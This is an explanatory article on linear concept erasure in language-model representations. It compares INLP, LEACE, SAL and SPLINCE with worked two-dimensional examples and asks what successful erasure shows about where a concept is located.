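# Why more than one subspace can be removed to erase a concept, and what that means for saying where the concept is

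## Erasing a concept and saying where it is

Concept erasure edits the internal vectors of a neural network so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. One use is fairness, since a system that screens job applicants should not take gender into account. Researchers also use erasure to study how networks work. If they delete a property from the vectors partway through a network and the output changes, they have some evidence that the network depended on that property. This does not by itself show that the property was located in whatever they deleted.

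Different erasure methods delete different subspaces. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that classifier relied on, and repeats until new classifiers fail. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which computes in one step the edit that stops every linear classifier from predicting the concept while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. INLP usually deletes far more than LEACE, and it is not obvious which deletion, if either, shows where the concept was.

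### Representations, concepts and probes

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous ones. The list that a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. In the standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of this research, a representation has 768 entries. BERT and most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as a shared channel between the parts of the network. Information that an early layer adds can therefore remain in the total many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

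Barez and colleagues use "concept" loosely, for any reusable unit of information, including units people have no name for. Erasure experiments need labels, so the erasure literature uses the word more strictly, for a labelled property of inputs, treated as a variable to predict from the representation. An eraser fitted to such labels removes whatever is associated with them in the data, which may be more or less than a person means by "gender" or "noun".

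A linear probe is a classifier used to read a concept from a representation. It multiplies each entry of the representation by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. With two classes, one list of weights is enough. That list is a vector in the same space as the representation, called the probe direction, and the score depends only on how far the representation lies along it. Some concepts need several directions. All the vectors you can make by scaling and adding a set of directions form a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin or its equivalent in more dimensions.

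Linear tools are attractive because networks seem to encode many concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, that position along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes behaviour accordingly. They consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Even where it holds, no individual coordinate of the residual stream has a special role, so the direction can point anywhere.

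### Removing a line from a plane

Suppose a network represents each noun of a gendered language with two numbers, so that each noun is a point in the plane. The network encodes grammatical gender in both coordinates, adding 1 to each for a masculine noun and subtracting 1 from each for a feminine noun. Each noun also has its own offsets, which are unrelated to gender and average to zero within each class. The masculine nouns therefore form a cloud around (1, 1) and the feminine nouns a cloud around (−1, −1). The next layer uses only the second coordinate.

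An eraser can slide every noun parallel to the diagonal, the line through the two cloud centres, until the noun lands on some other line through the origin. Both clouds then have their centre at the origin, and the average position of a noun no longer depends on its gender. The diagonal is the removed subspace, the set of directions that the edit maps to zero. The line on which the nouns land is the retained subspace. Choosing what to remove leaves open what to retain:

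| Retained line | A noun at (x, y) goes to | A noun at (3, 1) goes to | Distance moved | Next layer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the diagonal | ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2) | (1, −1) | 2.8 | (y − x)/2 |
| Horizontal axis | (x − y, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.4 | 0 for every noun |
| Vertical axis | (0, y − x) | (0, −2) | 4.2 | y − x |

All three edits are projections, meaning that applying one a second time changes nothing. The edit that keeps the perpendicular line is an orthogonal projection, and the two that keep an axis are oblique projections. All three remove the same line, but the next layer receives something different in each case. When the edit keeps the horizontal axis, that layer loses both the gender information and anything else the second coordinate carried, and any change in behaviour reflects both losses.

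Ravfogel and colleagues chose orthogonal projections because they take each point to the nearest point of the retained subspace. That is true for a fixed retained subspace, but *LEACE* points out that erasure constrains only what a projection must remove, so one can choose a retained subspace closer to the data. The noun at (3, 1) moves half as far when it lands on the horizontal axis as when it lands on the perpendicular. Landing on the horizontal axis also moves the nouns less on average if their own offsets vary much more in the first coordinate than in the second.

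An oblique projection can also preserve a neighbouring feature, but it can stretch other vectors, and *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a lower bound on that stretching. Suppose an experimenter wants to remove one direction of length 1 and keep another, and the cosine between them is ρ. Orthogonal removal reduces the squared length of the second direction from 1 to 1 − ρ². If the two directions do not lie on the same line, some oblique map removes the first and leaves the second unchanged, but any map that does so must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, orthogonal removal leaves 19 per cent of the second direction's squared length, while the oblique map stretches some vector by a factor of at least about 2.3.

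### What counts as erased

The usual standard of success is linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the two commonly used to train probes, squared error and cross-entropy, are both convex. Moving the two clouds so that they share a centre is enough to achieve linear guardedness.

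That definition comes from *LEACE*. The earlier one, from Ravfogel and colleagues, requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Data can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose half of the masculine nouns are at −2 on a line, the other half are at +2, and all the feminine nouns, equal in number to the masculine ones, are at 0. Both classes average 0, so no linear predictor does better than a constant under any convex loss. But a classifier that labels everything above 1 masculine is right three times out of four, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex loss. Anyone who claims to have erased a concept therefore needs to say which definition they used.

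Under either definition, the guarantee covers only linear readers. In the example just given, a nonlinear reader that measures distance from zero separates the genders without error, and the later layers of a network are also nonlinear. *LEACE* defends the restriction with evidence that networks encode many features in linear subspaces. It also conjectures that nobody can guard a concept against arbitrary nonlinear readers while leaving the rest of the representation intact, unless they know in detail how the data were generated.

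### Three claims in one sentence

To infer a concept's location from erasure, a researcher picks a layer, fits an eraser to the representations there, and removes a subspace. If probes then fail, or the network does worse at its task, the researcher concludes that the concept was in the removed subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues removed directions from word vectors until linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, and wrote that the gender subspace "is actually spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses behaviour as evidence instead, on the rationale that removing a property should hurt performance on a task if the network uses the property for that task.

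One meaning of "the concept is here" is that a probe can predict the concept from only the part of the representation that lies in the subspace. This is a weak claim. In the picture of the nouns, it is true of every line through the origin, including the diagonal and both axes, except the line perpendicular to the diagonal, because every other line has some component along the diagonal.

A stronger claim is that the concept can be read only from this subspace, so it can't be read from what remains after the subspace is removed. The horizontal axis fails this test because deleting it leaves the second copy of gender on the vertical axis. The diagonal passes, but both axes carried gender before the edit, so passing doesn't show that other lines carried no gender information. It also doesn't show that the removed subspace contains only the concept, since removing the whole plane passes too.

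Another claim is that the network reads the concept from a given line. We assumed that the next layer reads the second coordinate, so this claim is true of the vertical axis and false of the diagonal. Removing the diagonal will still change the network's behaviour if gender matters to the task, because the edit alters both coordinates. That result shows that the network depends on something the edit changed, but not that it reads the concept from the removed line.

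Most of the published warnings are about inferring that a network uses a concept because a probe can read it from the network's internal vectors. Elazar and colleagues stress that a probe's success is not evidence for or against the network using the information, and Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Barez and colleagues also note that a network may still use a concept even if its behaviour stays the same after an erasure, since a redundant copy or another pathway can make up for the loss. *LEACE* gives a necessary but weak condition for use, which is that the network's output, and therefore also its internal vectors, must share information with the concept.

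The word "only" is used just as loosely but gets less attention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request. If the vectors at a layer predict refusal, one can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those vectors changes how often the model refuses, one can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither finding is enough to identify "the" refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might give the same results. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. The proportion is only a rough guide, since their coding depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

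### When the question has a definite answer

If removing any one of several subspaces erases a concept, we need another criterion to say which of them is the concept's location. We could choose the smallest subspace that works, the one whose removal changes the vectors least, or whatever all the successful subspaces have in common. In a space of several hundred dimensions, there is no reason to expect these criteria to select the same subspace.

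To decide whether a question of this kind has a definite answer, mathematicians usually ask whether it is well-posed. By the definition Jacques Hadamard introduced in 1902, a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, there is only one, and small changes in the data change the solution only a little.

Every concept has at least one subspace whose removal erases it, since removing the entire representation erases every concept in it. But if the subspace must be a single direction, usually none will work for a concept with three classes, because the centres of the three classes seldom lie on one line.

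The clearest difficulty with erasure is that more than one edit can remove the same concept. *LEACE* says that the condition for linear guardedness alone is "far from identifying unique values" for the edit. It gets a single answer by also requiring the average squared change to the vectors to be as small as possible. That requirement is sensible for an edit, but it doesn't take into account what later layers do with the vectors.

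A unique answer can still be unstable. If the centres of the masculine and feminine clouds almost coincide, only one line passes through both, but a new sample of nouns may rotate it by 90 degrees.

In statistics, a quantity is called identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely, possibly up to differences declared not to matter. The vectors (1, 1) and (−2, −2) differ in length and sign but span the same line, so they are equivalent for the purpose of removing that line. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. The hypotheses in some equivalence classes differ in ways that matter much more than a change of sign. In steering, researchers add a vector to a representation to push the model's behaviour one way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in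 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, geometrically distinct vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour, so the effect alone is not enough to link a trait to one direction.

Whether "where is the concept?" has a single answer depends on what the question means. For the nouns on the sheet of paper, gender can be read from infinitely many lines. Only one of them, the diagonal, is the smallest subspace whose removal leaves a linear probe unable to detect gender. The next layer also gets gender from a single line, the vertical axis, but we know this only because the example stipulated it. In a trained network, an experimenter has to find out what the next layer uses, and successfully erasing the concept doesn't show this.

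## Which subspaces erase a concept exactly

To hide a concept from linear readers, an eraser has to remove the directions that separate the average representations of the classes. A theorem in *LEACE* proves that removing them is also enough. The theorem leaves almost everything else about the edit open, including what replaces the removed part.

### Equal class means

Write X for the representation of a randomly chosen input and Z for its class. Let μ be the mean of X over all inputs, μⱼ its mean within class j, and pⱼ the proportion of inputs in class j. *LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

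- X linearly guards Z, so no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean, so μⱼ = μ for every j.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class indicator, a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else.

Equal class means imply guardedness. A linear predictor computes scores Wx + b from a representation x, so its average score within class j is Wμⱼ + b, where μⱼ is the class mean. If the means all equal μ, the average score is Wμ + b for every class. When the loss is convex in the scores, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss on class j is at least the loss from giving every member of the class the score Wμ + b. Since that score is the same for all classes, the predictor does no better than one that ignores x and always outputs Wμ + b, and therefore no better than the best constant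 predictor.

The converse holds because a linear predictor can use any difference between the means. The best constant predictor under cross-entropy gives each class a probability equal to its proportion pⱼ. If we add a weight vector that lets the score for class j depend on x, the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, evaluated at zero, is −pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). Unless μⱼ = μ, a small step along μⱼ − μ lowers the loss, so the constant predictor is not optimal.

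The vector pⱼ(μⱼ − μ) is also the covariance of X with the indicator of class j, so the condition on covariances is equivalent to the condition on means. These vectors are the columns of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, and they span the mean-difference subspace. The columns sum to zero, so with k classes the subspace has at most k − 1 dimensions. When *LEACE* erased part of speech from BERT using 18 tags, the edit removed 17 dimensions.

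The paper gives another equivalent condition that matters for fairness: every linear predictor gives each class the same average score. Decisions can still favor one class, because they usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold, and classes with the same average score can pass it at different rates, like the earlier nouns at −2, 0 and +2.

### What an edit must remove

An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Adding b doesn't affect covariance, so the covariance of the edited representation with Z is PΣ_XZ. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, meaning that P sends the whole mean-difference subspace to zero.

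Many edits satisfy this condition. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, P has 589,824 entries. With two classes, the condition imposes only 768 linear equations on them and does not restrict b.

Orthogonal projections allow fewer choices, because the subspace removed determines the whole edit. An orthogonal projection erases the concept exactly if and only if the subspace it removes contains the mean-difference subspace. The mean-difference subspace is therefore the smallest subspace that works, the only one of its size that works, and the intersection of all the subspaces that work. So for exact linear erasure, the concept's location is the same whether we define it as the smallest subspace that works or as the part that all such subspaces share, although these definitions could have given different answers.

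Larger subspaces are much less informative. If removing 200 dimensions makes the means of two classes exactly equal, an experimenter can conclude that the direction from one mean to the other lies within those 200 dimensions, but has no reason to connect the other 199 with the concept.

Two subspaces that share only the origin can't both erase a concept exactly, since each would have to contain the mean differences. If an experiment seems to find two such subspaces, at least one of the erasures is incomplete or the experiment uses a laxer standard. Accuracy can be a much laxer standard when one class is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs without some feature belong to the rare class, and 20 per cent of inputs with it do. The class means differ, but no classifier that sees only this feature is more accurate than always guessing the common class, so the accuracy standard would count the concept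 as erased even before any edit.

Oblique projections, and affine edits that are not projections, also need an edit rank at least equal to the dimension of the mean-difference subspace. The edit rank is the rank of I − P, where P is the edit's matrix and I is the identity matrix. If P sends the mean-difference subspace to zero, then I − P leaves every vector in that subspace unchanged, so its rank must be at least the subspace's dimension.

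### What an edit can keep

With two classes, the mean-difference subspace is the line through δ = μ₁ − μ₂. Consider an edit of rank one, which computes a linear score vᵀx and subtracts that multiple of a fixed vector a, so that x becomes x − a(vᵀx). To send δ to zero, the edit must subtract exactly δ from δ, so a(vᵀδ) = δ. This forces a to lie along δ and vᵀδ to be nonzero. Apart from the constant b, every rank-one eraser therefore has the form

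P = I − δuᵀ/(uᵀδ), for some u with uᵀδ ≠ 0.

All of these edits are projections that remove the line through δ. They differ in what they retain, which is the set of vectors x with uᵀx = 0. Each edit subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, and u determines the multiple. Multiplying u by a nonzero constant doesn't change the edit, so u has 767 free numbers in BERT's space. For the gendered nouns in the plane, the retained line is the perpendicular when u = (1, 1), the horizontal axis when u = (0, 1) and the vertical axis when u = (1, 0).

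Mean projection sets u = δ, which makes the projection orthogonal. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends this to several classes. It uses a singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ to find perpendicular unit vectors in the mean-difference subspace, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and applies I − UUᵀ. If the user includes enough vectors to span the whole subspace, SAL is the same edit as mean projection. With fewer, some difference between the class means remains. *LEACE* proves that both methods guarantee linear guardedness under the right settings, which the original work on them had not shown.

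However, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that an invertible change of coordinates can alter a Euclidean edit even though all the same linear predictions can still be made.

### The edit that changes least

A two-dimensional example illustrates the remaining freedom. Let the signal S and the noise N be independent standard normal variables, let the representation be X = (S + N, N), and let the concept be the sign of S. S averages about 0.8 when it is positive and −0.8 when it is negative, while N averages zero in both cases. The difference between the two class means is therefore about (1.6, 0), so every exact affine eraser must send the horizontal axis to zero.

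A linear probe can predict the concept more accurately from both coordinates than from the horizontal axis alone. A probe given only the first coordinate is right 75 per cent of the time, and one given only the second does no better than chance. A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first recovers S exactly, so it is always right. Exact erasure does not require removing the second coordinate, even though that coordinate makes perfect prediction possible.

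Up to scale, every permitted u in this example is (1, −c) for some number c. The edit then turns (S + N, N) into (cN, N), with a mean squared change of 1 + (1 − c)². Mean projection has c = 0, which gives (0, N) and a change of 2. The change is smallest at c = 1, the LEACE edit, which gives (N, N) and a change of 1. *LEACE* uses a discrete version of this example, with coin flips in place of normal variables, and obtains the same two values.

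For two classes, LEACE sets u = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. This is also the probe direction that least-squares regression finds. LEACE uses this probe to calculate how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the mean difference δ. Removing the probe direction with an orthogonal projection would instead change the mean difference from (1.6, 0) to (0.8, 0.8), which is why INLP needs more than one pass on these data.

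With any number of classes, LEACE has the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

The whitening matrix W transforms the data to have variance 1 in every direction. Q projects orthogonally onto the mean-difference subspace of the whitened data, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE centres and whitens the vector, finds the part in the directions correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original vector.

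In the example, subtracting the second coordinate from the first whitens the data to (S, N). The class means still differ only along the first axis. Removing that axis gives (0, N), and undoing the whitening by adding the second coordinate back to the first gives (N, N). LEACE whitens with the inverse square root of Σ, but any other whitening matrix differs from it only by a rotation and gives the same edit.

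The least-change edit is unique because we can choose each edited coordinate separately, and each has only one best choice. Guardedness requires every edited coordinate to be a linear combination of the original ones that is uncorrelated with the concept. These combinations form a subspace, which contains exactly one nearest point to any given variable. In the example, the subspace consists of the multiples of N, so the least-change edit replaces S + N with N and leaves N unchanged.

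Each coordinate has its own best approximation, so weighting some coordinates more heavily in the total doesn't change the solution. LEACE is therefore optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance. Shifting the overall mean would add the squared length of the shift to the change, so LEACE's b keeps the mean where it was.

The edit that changes the sample least is not unique if the data never vary in some direction, because the edit can do anything in that direction without changing the sample more. This matters with small samples. For example, a sample of 500 representations with 768 entries each has at least 269 independent directions with no variation. LEACE leaves these directions unchanged, but other edits could alter them and still change the sample as little as LEACE does.

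Mean projection and LEACE are the same edit when Σ⁻¹δ lies along δ, which happens when the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the data. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for data with zero mean, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. It presents the standard way of steering a concept out of a model, projecting out the mean difference, as a special case of LEACE. On data that don't meet these conditions, the same projection still erases the concept once the data are centred, but it usually changes the vectors more than necessary.

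An edit that makes the least change on average can still change individual vectors a lot. *LEACE* reports that in early experiments, applying LEACE at every layer made the representations in some models grow until the computation failed, while SAL never caused this. On the data used to fit it, an exact LEACE edit can't increase the variance of any coordinate, because each edited coordinate is a least-squares approximation to the original. So the growth probably came from vectors unlike the fitting data or from numerical error. The remedy was a weighted average of the LEACE and SAL matrices. Any such average still erases the concept, since both matrices send the mean-difference subspace to zero. In the example, the average gives (cN, N) for some c between 0 and 1.

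An eraser that uses each input's label can change the vectors even less, and it doesn't need to remove a subspace. *LEACE* also derives this version, called Oracle LEACE. It subtracts μⱼ − μ from every vector in class j, which moves each class mean to the overall mean. In the example, the mean squared change falls to about 0.64. The vectors still vary along the horizontal axis, but no linear predictor of the sign of S can do better than a constant guess. The need to remove the mean-difference subspace therefore comes from applying the same affine edit to every input without knowing its label.

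### Keeping a task label

Least change is a reasonable default when an experimenter doesn't know which other information matters. An experimenter who does know can use the freedom in u to protect that information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation), which uses this freedom to keep the covariance between the representation and a task label. For example, an experimenter might want to remove gender from a CV-screening system's representations but keep profession, although the two are correlated in the training data.

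SPLINCE uses a task label Y, whose cross-covariance with X is Σ_XY. It requires PΣ_XZ = 0, as every exact eraser does. It also requires PΣ_XY = Σ_XY, so P leaves the directions correlated with the task unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least on average. Both conditions can hold only if the subspaces spanned by Σ_XZ and Σ_XY intersect only at the origin, because P can't both delete a direction and preserve it.

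The computation again begins and ends with whitening. In the whitened space, SPLINCE removes the concept directions and keeps the task directions and everything perpendicular to both sets of directions. LEACE keeps everything perpendicular to the concept directions. The two methods give the same result only if the concept and task directions are perpendicular after whitening, and Holstege and colleagues point out that being perpendicular before whitening isn't enough.

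Suppose the task label in the example is the sign of the first coordinate, S + N. Its covariance with the representation lies along (2, 1), so SPLINCE requires a u perpendicular to (2, 1) but not to the mean difference. Up to scale, the only such u is (1, −2), which gives the edited vector (2N, N).

| Eraser | u | Edited vector | Mean squared change | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
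| None | – | (S + N, N) | 0 | S |
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (0, N) | 2 | −N |
| LEACE | (1, −1) | (N, N) | 1 | 0 |
| SPLINCE | (1, −2) | (2N, N) | 2 | N |

SPLINCE keeps the covariance with the task by doubling the noise in the first coordinate. Before the edit, S and N contributed equally to that covariance. The edit removes S, so all of the covariance has to come from N. An edit can therefore preserve a covariance without preserving the information that produced it.

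Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance improves performance. They also report that SPLINCE can distort representations, because it prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping changes small, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Retrained readers and fixed networks

Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the mean-difference subspace as their nullspace if the data vary in every direction. If someone trains a new linear reader on the edited vectors without penalising large weights, it makes no difference which of the three they used.

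Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections A and B with the same nullspace. The difference between x and Ax lies in that nullspace, so B sends it to zero and BAx = Bx. B therefore maps the A-edited vector to the B-edited vector, and by the same argument A maps it back. A linear reader can absorb either map into its weights, so it can make the same predictions from either set of vectors. If the loss has a unique minimum, training on either set leads to identical predictions. In the example, a reader of (N, N) with weights a and b makes the same predictions as a reader of (0, N) with weight a + b on the second coordinate.

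Some measurements therefore depend only on the removed subspace. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much one concept interferes with another by erasing the first with LEACE and fitting a new probe for the second. Their score is the proportion of the probe's advantage over a constant guess that is lost after the erasure. If the probe is linear and has no weight penalty, mean projection would give the same score as LEACE.

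The equivalence no longer holds when a reader's weights are penalized. Suppose a reader is trained to predict N by minimizing its mean squared error plus the sum of its squared weights. The best such reader outputs N/2 from (0, N) and 2N/3 from (N, N). Both inputs contain the same information, but with (N, N) the reader can use two smaller weights in place of one large one, which reduces the penalty for the same output.

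Holstege and colleagues tested this case on short biographies, erasing gender and then training a penalised classifier to recognise professors. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training data and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE outperformed SAL and LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

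The later layers of a trained network can't adapt to an erasure unless someone retrains them. A rank-one erasure changes the output of a fixed linear reader with weights w by −(wᵀδ)(uᵀx)/(uᵀδ). If wᵀδ = 0, the reader was not using the mean difference, and none of these erasers affects it. Otherwise, the change depends on the choice of u, which the concept doesn't determine. The last column of the table shows this for a reader that subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Its output loses S in every case, but becomes −N, 0 or N depending on the eraser.

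Holstege and colleagues found large differences of this kind in three Llama language models, which they edited at the last layer without retraining the output step. Their prompts mentioned professions, each with one score for how strongly stereotype links the word to men, as with "plumber", and another for how strongly the word's meaning links it to men, as with "waiter" as opposed to "waitress". They erased the stereotype score and measured how the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she" depended on each score.

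All three erasers had similar effects on the dependence on stereotype. Before the edit, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by between 3.6 and 4.0, depending on the model. Afterwards the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly below the value of 1 that would mean no dependence. The factor for a one-unit increase in the factual score varied much more:

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
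|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

In Llama 2 13B, the SPLINCE factor is almost seven times the SAL factor, although both edits remove the same direction. Someone who used only SAL might conclude that the stereotype direction also carries most of what the model uses to tell waiters from waitresses, yet after SPLINCE the model relies on factual gender more than before. SPLINCE was designed to protect factual gender, so a smaller loss is expected, but in two of the three models reliance on factual gender increased. This may be the same amplification as in the two-variable example, where what remains has to make up for the covariance that the edit removed.

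Retraining a classifier can also reverse part of an erasure's effect. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT representations of biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly predicted their profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent and the gap to 0.158. This can happen even with perfect linear guardedness, because equal means for all men and all women don't imply equal means for male and female nurses, and the retrained classifier could use differences within professions.

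### Nonlinear readers and new data

Linear erasure works better in the two-variable example than it usually does. After any of the edits in the table, the representation depends only on N, which is independent of S, so no reader, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept. Equal means don't normally guarantee this. If the noise is three times as large when S is negative as when it is positive, the mean difference stays the same and LEACE replaces both coordinates with the noise. A nonlinear reader that classifies by distance from zero, as in the earlier example of the nouns, is then correct about 74 per cent of the time with the best threshold.

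*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erasers against nonlinear classifiers as well. Some methods try to make the whole distribution of the representation independent of the concept, which is a stronger goal. Others use kernels, which apply linear methods to nonlinear functions of the data. According to *LEACE*, erasers fitted with one kernel have not worked well against classifiers that use another.

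The theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows the true class means. In practice, the experimenter estimates them from a sample, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that guardedness on that sample doesn't automatically extend to unseen data. With 100 examples of each sign in the original two-variable example, the estimated mean difference is typically about 5 degrees away from the horizontal axis, so mean projection removes a slightly wrong line. On new data, the class means are still about 0.14 apart, compared with 1.6 before the edit, and a linear probe with enough examples can detect that gap.

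## Why iterative nullspace projection removes many more dimensions

Exact erasure of a two-class concept requires removing only one direction, the difference between the class means, but INLP usually removes many more. When researchers erased part of speech from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. INLP removes more because it targets the direction a classifier uses to predict the concept, and the class means usually still differ afterward.

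### The algorithm

INLP starts with a set of representations and a label for each one. Every round has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the current vectors. With two classes, its weights form a single vector w.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors with no component along its weights. With two classes and w scaled to length 1, this projection is I − wwᵀ.
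3. Apply the projection to all the vectors and return to step 1.

In principle, the process stops when no new linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common class. But the published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, and Ravfogel and colleagues admit that their choice was somewhat arbitrary. In one test, they removed information about a writer's dialect from a system that predicts the sentiment of tweets. The first 180 rounds greatly reduced the difference in the system's performance between the two dialect groups and lowered its accuracy only a little, but later rounds lowered its accuracy more.

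A stopping rule based on accuracy also needs fresh data. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, considers a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each vector to the class with the closer mean. If a projection has made the two class means identical on a dataset and we set one example aside, the mean of the rest of its class moves away from it, so a classifier trained on the remaining data gets that example wrong. Johansson proves this for mean projection and finds a similar effect with INLP. Within a few rounds of INLP, classifiers tested on held-out parts of the same dataset do much worse than chance. Chance accuracy on those data could therefore result from this artefact offsetting some remaining information about the concept.

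Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new probe direction is perpendicular to all the previous ones if the loss is convex and the probe is trained by stochastic gradient descent starting from zero weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient on one example is a multiple of that example's vector. After the first round, every vector is perpendicular to the first probe direction, so weights trained from zero on those vectors are perpendicular to it too.

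A product of projections is guaranteed to be a projection when the removed directions are perpendicular to one another, as they are in INLP. INLP's final matrix is therefore an orthogonal projection that removes exactly the subspace spanned by the probe directions. The published code doesn't depend on the proof's conditions, because it collects the probe directions and computes the projection that removes their span. This also prevents rounding errors from building up.

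They also show that a single round shrinks the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between the vectors' positions along the removed direction. The distance between two words that the classifier scores equally therefore doesn't change. But this result takes the direction as given, so it doesn't show that the classifier's direction was the best one to remove. It also doesn't limit the number of rounds.

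### What the first experiments removed

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors in which each word has one fixed list of 300 numbers. They measured each word's position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and took the 7,500 most male, the 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral words. They then ran INLP for 35 rounds. A classifier for three classes can have three weight vectors, so the 35 rounds may have removed as many as 105 dimensions. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

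They also erased gender from short biographies, using 100 rounds when they represented each biography by its word counts, 150 when they used summed word vectors and 300 when they used BERT. With two classes, 300 rounds can remove 39 per cent of BERT's 768 dimensions. In each round, they trained the classifier only on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, so that INLP would hide gender within professions as well as overall. The data covered 28 professions, and equalizing the means of men and women in all of them requires removing at most 28 directions. Hiding gender within professions can therefore account for only a small part of the 300.

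"Null It Out" (2020) proposed that several directions each capture part of the relation between the vectors and gender. To support this, it compared ten rounds of INLP with the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as the differences between "woman" and "man" and between "she" and "he". Accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after INLP but only to 80.7 per cent after the hand-picked removals. The paper concluded that word vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would struggle to think of. The comparison shows that INLP's directions were better ones to remove, but not that erasure needed so many.

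### Reading a concept and removing it

The example from the last section, X = (S + N, N) with the sign of S as the concept, shows where the extra directions come from. The best probe direction is (1, −1), which recovers S exactly. INLP removes this direction in its first round, leaving each vector's position along the diagonal, which is proportional to S + 2N. That position has a correlation of 1/√5, about 0.45, with S, so a new probe can still predict the sign of S about 65 per cent of the time.

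INLP therefore runs a second round. Only one direction is left, so removing it sends every vector to zero. The mean squared change is 3, compared with 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. The edit also destroys N, which has nothing to do with the concept. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* bases a theorem about such counts on this example.

Other choices for the first removal lead to different results:

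| Direction removed | What remains is proportional to | Accuracy of the best new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the probe direction | S + 2N | 65% |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | N | 50% |
| (0, 1) | S + N | 75% |
| (1, 1) | S | 100% |

The best direction for reading the concept is therefore not the best one to remove. A probe does well if it finds a combination of coordinates in which the noise cancels, even if that means giving weight to a coordinate that contains only noise. An eraser has to remove the mean difference, however noisy the data are in that direction. If c is the cosine between the probe direction and the mean difference, removing the probe direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance between the means. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so 71 per cent of the distance remains.

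The same problem arose earlier in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe two sensors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One records a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives them equal and opposite weights, although the second doesn't pick up the brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

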